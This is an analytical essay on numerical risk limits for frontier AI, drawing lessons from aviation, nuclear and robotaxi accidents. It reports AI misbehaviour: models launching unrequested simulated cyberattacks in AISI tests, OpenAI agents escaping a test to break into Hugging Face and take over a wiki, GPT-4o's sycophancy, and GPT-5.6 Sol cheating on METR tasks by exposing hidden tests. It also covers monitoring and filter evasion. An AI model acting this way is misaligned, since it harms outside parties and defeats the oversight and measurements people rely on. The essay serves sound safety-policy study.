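Company policies and laws often state the size of the harms they are meant to prevent. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or the death or grave injury of thousands of people. When Anthropic introduced its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe.

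California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, sets a much lower threshold. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as one in which a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

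| Source | People harmed | Economic damage or property loss | Maximum allowed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, catastrophic failure condition | Two or more deaths | Usually loss of the airplane | About 10⁻⁹ per flight hour |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | None |
| RAISE Act as first passed | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion | None |
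| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None |

The last column matters more than the differences in size. California's law refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk, but one company could consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of 60 deaths material while another does not. To turn the definition into a limit, legislators would have to add a probability and a unit of exposure, much as British nuclear regulators do when they set yearly frequencies for accidents that kill 100 people.

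The single-incident rule also excludes harm that builds up over many incidents. If a model contributed to 1,000 deaths in separate incidents, none would meet California's definition, although the total would be 20 times the threshold. Raman and colleagues would count some cumulative harms as intolerable risks, such as illegal discrimination against large numbers of people. Cumulative harms are harder to attribute to one model, which may be why legislators prefer single incidents.

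### What companies must promise

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closer to requiring a limit. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives developers of models with systemic risk one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must state in advance how they will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable.

Usually this means defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities and may also use risk estimates. Where tiers are unsuitable, the company can propose other criteria. It must justify its choice, leave a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The Code does not set a maximum acceptable probability for any harm, so two companies can comply while accepting very different risks.

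SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored the commitments in 12 companies' published safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The criteria came largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

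All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Several companies judged risk relative to their competitors' models, which could lower standards across the industry if each company treats the others' latest release as the baseline.

These scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgment, and the criteria follow a risk management framework that SaferAI researchers helped propose. A low total therefore doesn't show that a company is unsafe. The finding on risk tolerance is more reliable, because anyone can check whether a company's framework states a probability and severity.

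### Proposals for limits on risk itself

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed numerical limits on risk in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). Under such a threshold, for example, a model must not raise the probability of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because they refer directly to what people want to avoid, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to decide where to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions about particular models.

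Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, also warn that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe may give a very broad range instead of a clear threshold. They recommend wide safety margins, comparison with a suitable baseline (such as what someone could do with a search engine), and setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now rather than better ones after an accident.

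Comparing risk with a baseline is also problematic because the baseline changes. Each new model can add slightly less risk than the rule permits while the models together add a great deal, as can happen with small changes to a nuclear plant.

### From a test result to a risk

In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published failure rates that resemble risk measurements. In simulated tests, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested cyberattack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a company that supplies their software.

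These percentages show how often the models behaved this way in that test. Three things are missing for an estimate of risk:

- **Exposure:** how often real users give the model a similar assignment with similar access. Testers choose situations in which a failure is possible, while most real tasks offer no such opportunity.
- **Safeguards in use:** how often other protections would stop the attack. AISI tested Astra with OpenAI's filters for cyberattacks switched off.
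- **Severity:** what a real attack would have damaged. The targets in the test were simulated, so nobody was harmed.

Probabilistic risk assessment could supply these missing parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) describes a version for general-purpose models. Assessors start from aspects of the model, such as its skills, knowledge and the tools it can use, and ask what hazards each could create. They trace the path from each hazard to harm in society, and estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten. They record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

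Suppose companies use an AI agent to look for weaknesses in their own networks. The relevant aspects are the agent's hacking skill and its network access. The hazard is that the agent can reach a software supplier's systems, and the harm is a costly failure at the supplier's customers. The value for the second step is AISI's figure for Astra, and all the other values are invented.

| Step | Value | Events left per year |
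|---|---|---|
| Assignments in which the agent can reach a supplier | 10,000 a year | 10,000 |
| Agent attacks the supplier without being asked | 29% | 2,900 |
| Filters and human monitors miss the attack | 1 in 100 | 29 |
| Supplier's own defenses fail | 1 in 20 | 1.5 |
| Damage spreads to customers and costs at least $10 million | 1 in 10 | 0.15 |

The result is about one such loss every seven years. Assessors who use power-of-ten bands would put the likelihood between once a year and once in ten years, and the severity between $10 million and $100 million. A regulator could compare this with a limit, but could not do so with the 29% alone.

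The estimate is much less certain than the test result. If each of the four invented values could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the frequency could plausibly be about nine times higher or lower, from more than one loss a year to one in about 60 years. If all four are wrong by a factor of three in the direction that raises the estimate, or all four in the direction that lowers it, the estimate is off by a factor of 81.

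The steps may also depend on each other, which Touzet and colleagues say most work on AI risk overlooks. A model capable enough to attack a supplier may also be good at making the attack look like ordinary work. If the filters and monitors then miss one attack in five instead of one in 100, the expected number of losses rises from one every seven years to about three a year.

AISI's rates are more informative as a comparison between models. If everything else in the table stayed the same, replacing Astra with Sol would reduce the losses to about one every 32 years. Most errors in the invented values would cancel out in the comparison. The comparison is valid only if the safeguards catch both models' attacks equally often, which a test without safeguards can't show.

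Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system can find ways to fail that nobody included in the diagram. The equipment in a nuclear plant does not search for ways around containment. Their method makes assumptions visible, so critics can challenge them one at a time, but like any PRA it omits the paths to failure that assessors miss.

Touzet and colleagues compared risk management in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine estimates of probability with fixed requirements, such as aviation's ban on catastrophic single failures. The researchers would like equivalent requirements for AI but doubt that current models allow strong ones, because developers can't inspect a trained network and confirm that it will never do something. In the example, the company could still apply a fixed rule outside the model by giving the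 agent no network connection to its suppliers, which would protect them however the model behaved.

### Why misuse is hard to put a number on

Aviation's numerical limits and the NRC's 1986 nuclear safety goals both exclude sabotage. The NRC said at the time that it had no basis for measuring that risk. Much of the concern about AI involves deliberate acts, including cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, so the best-known numerical limits in other industries offer no direct precedent for limiting these risks.

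Part of the difficulty is that attackers adapt. Suppose a filter misses one in 1,000 harmful requests. That is a fair estimate of its failure rate when ordinary users make such requests by accident. But a determined attacker can reword the same request 1,000 times, and if each attempt has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of getting through, the probability that at least one succeeds is 63%. Once an attacker finds wording that works, others can copy it, and the old failure rate no longer applies. Independent layers of protection also help less, because an attacker looks for whatever gets past all of them.

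Past frequency is also a weak guide. The number of people who tried to make a biological weapon before capable models existed does not show how many will try once a model can help them. Touzet and colleagues recommend threat modeling, in which analysts specify an adversary and trace how that adversary could cause harm. They also suggest structured expert judgment where data are missing. This can give a probability, but it depends heavily on opinions about people's intentions.

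Nuclear security offers a better precedent than nuclear safety goals. The NRC requires plants to defend against a specified attacking force, without estimating how often such a force will appear. Capability thresholds that refer to a person with basic scientific training work similarly. Developers could make these thresholds numerical by limiting the chance that such a person succeeds after, say, 100 hours of trying. Testers could measure at least part of this with volunteers and harmless substitute tasks, and governments could separately judge how many people are likely to try.

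### Who should set the limits

Khlaaf and Myers West think the most serious problem is that AI companies and like-minded safety organizations are deciding how much risk the public should bear. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a risk and society's representatives should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, however, he himself recommended an upper bound of about one death per 10,000 people per year and a design target of one in 100 million.

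They argue that AI developers have taken over the second task, and that talk of an arms race with China helps developers justify lower standards than a public debate would produce. Companies do have a conflict of interest, since a stricter limit can delay a product. Their scores on risk tolerance also suggest that they seldom state a limit outsiders could check when left to themselves.

Khlaaf and Myers West's claim that broad democratic deliberation largely produced the safety thresholds for critical systems in the US fits nuclear power fairly well but aviation badly. The NRC spent years consulting on its nuclear safety goals and tried them out before adopting them. Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit began as a rough calculation by British officials. Experts can evidently choose a limit that works well, although in both industries they worked for a regulator, not the manufacturer.

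Raman and colleagues report that at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and 27 countries and the EU said they intended to do the same. Both groups said they would consult others.

Developers know their models best and can revise a threshold faster than a legislature can amend a law. That is a good reason to have them estimate the risk, but a weak reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable. Touzet and colleagues outline a similar division of labor, in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They leave the choice of limits to policymakers.

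California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework but sets no minimum for what it must quantify. The law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. Developers write their own frameworks, so they can promise "appropriate" measures, which are much harder to enforce than a promise to keep a risk below a stated number. A legal minimum for what every framework must quantify would remove the advantage of making vague promises.

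## What happened when a failure was misclassified or left out?

A limit on failures protects people only if engineers have listed the failure and put it in the right class. Official investigators have traced several accidents with aircraft, reactors and driverless cars to errors in this listing or classification. Two episodes at OpenAI can be compared with these accidents, although most of what is known about the OpenAI episodes comes from the company.

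### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is high. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that lowers the nose by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor gave a high reading for the angle of attack. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but it acted again five seconds after they released the switches if the reading was still high.

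Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a major failure condition, which may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reviewed the rating in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would notice the stabilizer moving, counter it immediately and, if it continued, follow a memorized procedure that includes switching off the stabilizer's electric motor. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, but did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have set off a stall warning and messages about airspeed and altitude.

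Because Boeing rated the condition as major, it did not need a fault tree or a failure modes and effects analysis, and MCAS could rely on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. Over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, 737s had 25 stall warnings during or soon after takeoff, most of them from faulty sensors. That is about one per ten million hours, a hundred times rarer than the limit for a major condition, so one sensor was reliable enough for that rating. If Boeing had rated the condition as catastrophic, it could not have used a single sensor, however reliable, because the rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe.

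In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit on each stabilizer movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The stabilizer can move only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations were enough to move it to its limit. Boeing's pilots reevaluated the hazard in a simulator and kept its rating, but the tests never included an unintended movement of the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing also considered repeated activations no worse than one, because it expected pilots to undo each of them. It did not update the stabilizer's safety assessment, so the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about the larger limit.

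On October 28, 2018, a newly installed sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees too high. This triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushes the airplane's nose down. MCAS activated 12 times over almost four minutes before the crew understood the problem and switched off the motor it used to move the stabilizer. They landed safely. The next morning another crew took off in the same airplane with the same fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the airplane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

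In its first correction, in November 2018, the FAA kept the assumption about pilots and told crews to follow the existing procedure and leave the motor switched off. On March 10, 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX gave a false reading shortly after takeoff. Based on flight data, the crew appears to have switched off the motor, but by then the airplane was so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling back on the controls. They apparently switched the motor on again, MCAS lowered the nose once more, and the airplane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

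The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It made seven recommendations, including that manufacturers of all US airliners test their assumptions about pilots against every alert a failure could trigger. The FAA and industry had already warned in a joint 2002 study that methods for judging human error in safety assessments were unsatisfactory.

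In its review of the redesigned airplane, the FAA (2021) listed the single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second. The new software compares the readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never moves the stabilizer farther than pilots can counter with the control column.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The act also led the FAA to emphasize pilots' response times in its 2024 guidance. That guidance replaced a version from 1988 but still lets manufacturers assume that pilots will respond correctly to a recognizable warning.

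The wrong rating was one of several causes. Indonesia's final report listed nine contributing factors in the first crash, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). A repair shop had probably miscalibrated the sensor, and the pilots' manual did not mention MCAS. But a second sensor would have made the miscalibration much less dangerous, and the "major" rating allowed Boeing to rely on a single sensor.

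### Three Mile Island

According to the NRC, the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress in 1956 that public safety depended partly on recognizing every accident that could release unsafe amounts of radioactive material. For accidents in which a reactor loses its cooling water, regulators concentrated on a sudden break in the largest pipe, because they reasoned that a plant that could survive such a break could also survive a small leak. In 1975 the *Reactor Safety Study* found that small leaks contributed more to the risk, but four years later the rules and operator training still gave priority to large breaks.

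On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Steam in the system raised the water level in the only tank where they could read it, which made the system look too full. They had been trained to avoid overfilling it, so they cut back the emergency cooling. The valve leaked for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

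President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident, led by John Kemeny, found that the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and that the operators there had also cut back the cooling. Davis-Besse was running at low power and escaped damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, warned colleagues that the same mistake could uncover a reactor core, but the company did not pass the warning on to Three Mile Island.

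The NRC then required plants to install direct indicators of valve position and instruments that show how close the cooling water is to boiling, and to provide more training on accidents with several failures. Plants rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms such as temperature and pressure, so operators no longer had to identify an accident before responding, and the procedures can help even in an accident that nobody has classified.

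Kemeny's commission and a separate inquiry for the NRC urged the agency to explain its safety objectives more clearly, according to the NRC's history. That work led to the numerical goals of 1986.

### Fukushima

The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi plant planned for a much smaller tsunami than the one that hit it. The original permit was based on a height of 3.1 meters, and the owner, TEPCO, raised this to 5.7 meters in 2002. In 2008 its engineers calculated that an earthquake off Fukushima could cause a tsunami as high as 15.7 meters at the site. The calculation relied on a government forecast that TEPCO considered uncertain. The company asked a civil engineering society to study the question and built no new defenses in the meantime.

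The design basis did not include a long power failure. Under a Japanese guideline from 1990, designers did not need to consider one, on the grounds that workers could be expected to repair the power lines or the emergency generators in time.

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the grid, and its diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a wave of about 14 meters flooded the low-lying rooms that held most of the generators and switchboards. The first four reactors lost nearly all their power, and three cores melted over the following days. The generators could back each other up against ordinary breakdowns, but the flood was a common-cause failure, meaning that one event disabled several of them at once.

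In 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima nuclear accident man-made and blamed regulators for being too close to the companies they regulated. In March 2025, however, Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives, accepting that they could not have foreseen such a large tsunami. Whether TEPCO misclassified the hazard therefore depends partly on how much weight it should have given an uncertain forecast.

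Japan created a new regulator, whose 2013 rules require operators to estimate the largest tsunami each plant could plausibly face and to protect the plant against it. Operators must also prepare for a long loss of power and a melting core, preparations that were previously voluntary.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered nuclear plants in 2012 to keep portable pumps and generators ready for a loss of power, whatever its cause. It made this a permanent rule in 2019, but the commissioners voted three to two to remove a proposed requirement that the equipment withstand the latest estimates of floods and earthquakes at each site. Critics pointed out that an outdated flood estimate had been part of the problem at Fukushima.

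### The Cruise robotaxi

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had programmed its cars to stay where they were after some kinds of collision and to pull over after others to avoid blocking traffic.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, ran into her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as it was programmed to do. It dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles an hour, and she was seriously injured. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise's lawyers, found that one camera still showed the woman's legs, but the software neither classified nor tracked them as part of a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realized that something had happened and would not have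 driven on without checking.

Pulling over usually makes a crash scene safer, because a car stopped in a lane can cause another collision or delay an ambulance. But any movement is dangerous when someone is under the car. Cruise's car had the option of staying in place, but Cruise had assumed the car could identify the type of collision. When it can't do so with confidence, staying in place is probably the better default, since a blocked lane usually does less harm than dragging a person.

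Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay put after a similar crash. It estimated that, without the change, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about five million miles without a human driver. By the rule of three, they would have needed 30 million miles without such a crash to rule out even the higher rate. Ordinary driving was therefore unlikely to expose the problem in time. Analysts using STPA might have found it sooner, because they would have asked when the command to pull over could be dangerous.

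California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash. The state's motor vehicle department said Cruise had not initially shown it footage of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Waymo and school buses

Drivers in the US generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off, because children may be crossing. Waymo had programmed its cars to stop for school buses, but in September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed one driving around the front of a stopped bus while children were getting off.

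In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. Austin's school district counted 19 illegal passes from the start of the school year to late November, including several after Waymo said it had updated its software. Nobody had been hurt, but in December Waymo recalled 3,067 cars because their software could make them slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on too early.

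The recall changed the software's behavior around buses, but the district reported further violations after the update. In January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation. The car evidently has to judge correctly when a hazard has passed, as well as recognize it. As with the construction zones, Waymo's crash comparison with human drivers could not have revealed this problem.

### The sycophancy rollback

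On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In its account of the episode, OpenAI said that its usual tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy, and the company relied on the favorable results. It attributed the change partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another signal that had limited flattery.

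OpenAI already knew about this kind of failure, because its published guidelines told models not to be sycophantic, but it had no measurement of sycophancy that could stop a release. The company's policy for severe risks would not have supplied one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in a version dated ten days before the update, tracked three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A new category had to meet five criteria, including a plausible path to "severe harm", such as thousands of deaths, and harm that was either immediate or impossible to remedy. A model that gradually worsens many people's judgment would probably fail both of these criteria. The new version had also dropped persuasion, the category in the previous version closest to sycophancy.

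After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability as reasons to block a release, even if it could not measure them precisely. The second change was larger because it let testers' judgment overrule good scores.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's framework already had a category for cyberattacks, though not for flattery. A model reached the "High" level if, for example, it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The framework then required security controls, as well as other safeguards if outsiders could misuse a released model or if OpenAI used a potentially misaligned model on a large scale internally. It did not require those other safeguards for tests of an unreleased model.

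The framework did mention that models might get out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running them, but it linked this danger to "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction. Long-range autonomy and "undermining safeguards" were each only a "research category", an area for further study without its own capability threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that predates the break-in, included a model's evasion of its developer's controls in its definition of "loss of control".

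In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed later that month that the models were running with reduced refusals of cyber requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs of models escaping their test environments.

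OpenAI had also ranked its activities by risk and focused its monitoring on those it considered most dangerous, which were internal use of its most advanced models and those models' main training runs, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had not monitored every test or training run in which a model used tools. Besides leaving a gap in its categories, OpenAI misjudged severity, because a test of hacking ability gives a model both the skill and the opportunity to attack.

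OpenAI now requires monitoring for all tests and reinforcement-learning runs with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

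By November 2026, OpenAI was also training its most advanced models without live internet access and requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It has also begun to use safety cases.

OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company stressed the new measures were not just a reaction to the break-in. Another reason was evidence that a different model, Astra, might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

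The categories also affected what the public learned. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in spring 2026, and that the company did not disclose the takeover because it did not count as a security incident. In September, OpenAI introduced a procedure for disclosing misaligned behavior that falls short of a security breach and released reports on six cases. It said no industry-wide standard for such disclosures existed, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

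### Three kinds of mistake

| Mistake | Case | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing category | Fukushima, power failure | A guideline told designers to ignore a long loss of power |
| Missing category | Sycophancy | No release test measured it |
| Missing category | Hugging Face | Escape from a test had no capability threshold of its own |
| Wrong severity | 737 MAX | Boeing rated a potentially catastrophic failure as major |
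| Wrong severity | Three Mile Island | Regulators treated small leaks as a milder version of large ones |
| Right category, wrong assumption | Fukushima, tsunami | The planned wave was less than half as high as the real one |
| Right category, wrong assumption | Cruise | The car could not always tell one kind of collision from another |
| Right category, wrong assumption | Waymo | The car misjudged when it could drive on |

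The groups overlap. Boeing's rating was wrong because it relied on a false assumption about pilots, so the 737 MAX could also go in the last group. A better rating scale would not have helped, since the existing one already had a suitable class.

The people responsible knew about all three missing categories. The Japanese guideline mentioned a long power failure in order to exclude it, OpenAI's guidelines prohibited flattery, and its framework described models that bypass a sandbox. But in each case, the failure was missing from the list that determined what engineers had to test or build. Warnings had also preceded the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. These cases cannot show how often such warnings turn out to be right, because investigators look for ignored warnings after an accident and nobody keeps a similar record of warnings that came to nothing.

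## Should failure categories be fixed before deployment?

If a known failure is missing from the list of things engineers must test, nobody has to act on it until it hurts someone. One proposed remedy is for AI developers to fix their failure categories before deployment. The argument for this has four premises:

1. **Severity determines how often a failure may happen.** A developer that classifies a failure only after seeing how often it occurs can pick a class whose limit it already meets. The observed rate then sets the limit.
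2. **The design depends on the classes.** Engineers add a backup or a human check because a failure would be severe. Adding one to a finished product costs more and may be impossible.
3. **Counting requires definitions.** Two people who disagree about what a failure is will calculate different rates from the same logs.
4. **The people who sort failures afterwards have an interest in the result.** They usually work for the developer, which may have to withdraw its product if the count is too high.

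### Who argues this for AI

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) comes closest to making the full case for fixing failure categories before deployment. It proposes that evaluators register the harm categories, the failure rates their tests could detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria before anyone decides whether to deploy. This would create a public record and prevent "post-hoc reframing" of the results.

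Levy and Perl support part of the case for fixing failure categories before deployment. In their scheme, a public authority sets the limit before testing. They compare this with the industrial standard IEC 61508, which requires engineers to know a system's integrity level before they design it, because the level determines what evidence they will need. But Levy and Perl would fix a rate and a range of inputs, not a full list of categories.

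*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered those interpretations beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party, which helps prevent "goal-post shifting". *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) warns that adjusting a threshold after seeing the outcomes introduces selection bias.

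The premise about severity holds only in a narrower form. British regulators based aviation's one-in-a-billion limit partly on how often airplanes were already crashing. But that rate came from earlier airplanes, and a manufacturer could not relax the limit by pointing to the record of its own new design.

The premise about design is easier to defend. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a failure budget for each use of a language model and allows an undetected failure rate of 0.1% in its strictest class. A team that puts a product in this class must build monitoring that can detect failures at that level, which considerably limits how it can deploy the model. A team that chose the class after deployment might find that its monitoring could not measure the rate.

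Classifying failures before deployment reduces the developer's conflict of interest but does not remove it. Boeing rated the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down software before the airplane entered service, and the rating was still wrong. A developer that classifies in advance can't adjust the classes to suit the failure count, because it doesn't know which failures will happen, but it does know which ratings would be expensive. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* also calls for independent evaluators, since no change in method resolves a conflict of interest.

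### How twelve failures can pass a limit of five

Suppose a company allows at most five serious failures of any one kind per year. In one year its AI agents wrongly delete customer records 12 times, which breaks the limit. The company then looks more closely and finds three kinds of failure: the agent chose the wrong database in four cases, the wrong customer in four and the wrong dates in four. Each kind is now within the limit, although the agents have not improved.

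The table shows how much this matters for agents that average 12 such failures a year, with the actual number varying by chance.

| How the company counts | Passes if there are | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of failure | At most 5 in total | 2% |
| Three equally common kinds, defined beforehand | At most 5 of each | 48% |
| Three kinds, defined afterwards to suit the count | At most 15 in total | 84% |

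Defining the failure categories before deployment helps, but it is not enough. Having three limits instead of one raises the chance of passing from 2% to 48%, even if the company is honest.

Aviation's limits have the same weakness, since they control total risk only if the number of failure conditions stays bounded. The regulators' assumption of at most 100 catastrophic conditions is easier to defend for airliners, which change slowly, than for an AI agent that can gain dozens of tools in one update.

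A limit on the total solves this problem. In Levy and Perl's scheme, all failure modes share one risk budget, so splitting a mode in three also splits its share. *Evaluation Blindness* gives a formula for tracking such a budget during use:

budget used = (sum of severity weights ÷ thousands of requests) ÷ budget × 100%

For example, if a product has 12 failures in 20,000 requests and each failure has a weight of 1, the weighted failure rate is 0.6 per thousand. If the budget is 1 per thousand, the company has used 60% of it, and the product's status is "elevated". If each failure has a weight of 2, the company has used 120% and breached the budget. Sorting the failures into kinds doesn't change the result, but lowering their severity afterwards does, so the company also has to define the severity weights in advance.

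A rule for when two failures are of the same kind would help too. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) defines a failure mode as all the incidents that the same concrete guardrail would detect or prevent. The guardrail has to be specific enough for engineers to build without further interpretation. If showing a person the records before deletion would have stopped all 12 mistakes, they are one failure mode. A company that wanted three modes could still propose separate checks on the database, the customer and the dates, so it should have to name its guardrails before it counts failure modes.

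The denominator can also be manipulated. Twelve wrong deletions in 200,000 deletion commands is a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵. If the company divides by all 20 million commands its agents issued, the rate falls to 6 × 10⁻⁷. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an audit of damage by AI agents, shows how many such choices there are. Its researchers wrote down their criteria before running the models they used for their main results. The second version of their plan settled five choices that the first had left open, including the minimum denominator for one of their rates.

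### Three scores for one model

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and got three very different scores, depending on how it classified cheating (METR, 2026). METR reports results as a 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. Some of the model's submissions included code that exploited the test environment to reveal hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

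| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the standard rule. Counting cheating as success could reverse that order.

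METR already had its rule when it tested the model, so it could not have chosen the rule to produce a particular score. But the rule did not make the score reliable, and METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities, to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors. By publishing all three figures, METR at least showed readers how much the score depended on the rule.

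A developer could prefer the high figure to help advertise the model, or the low one to help show that it was below a capability threshold.

The right category also depends on what the evaluator is measuring. An evaluator testing whether a model can write software has good reason to count a cheating attempt as a failure, while one testing whether the model is safe should count it as evidence that the model breaks rules. METR lists cheating among the model's undesirable tendencies. Developers therefore have to decide in advance both what they are measuring and what counts as a failure.

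### Failures that nobody has thought of

Any list of failure modes fixed before deployment will omit failures nobody has imagined. This is a much weaker objection to fixing severity classes early, because people can rank an unfamiliar failure by its effects as soon as it happens.

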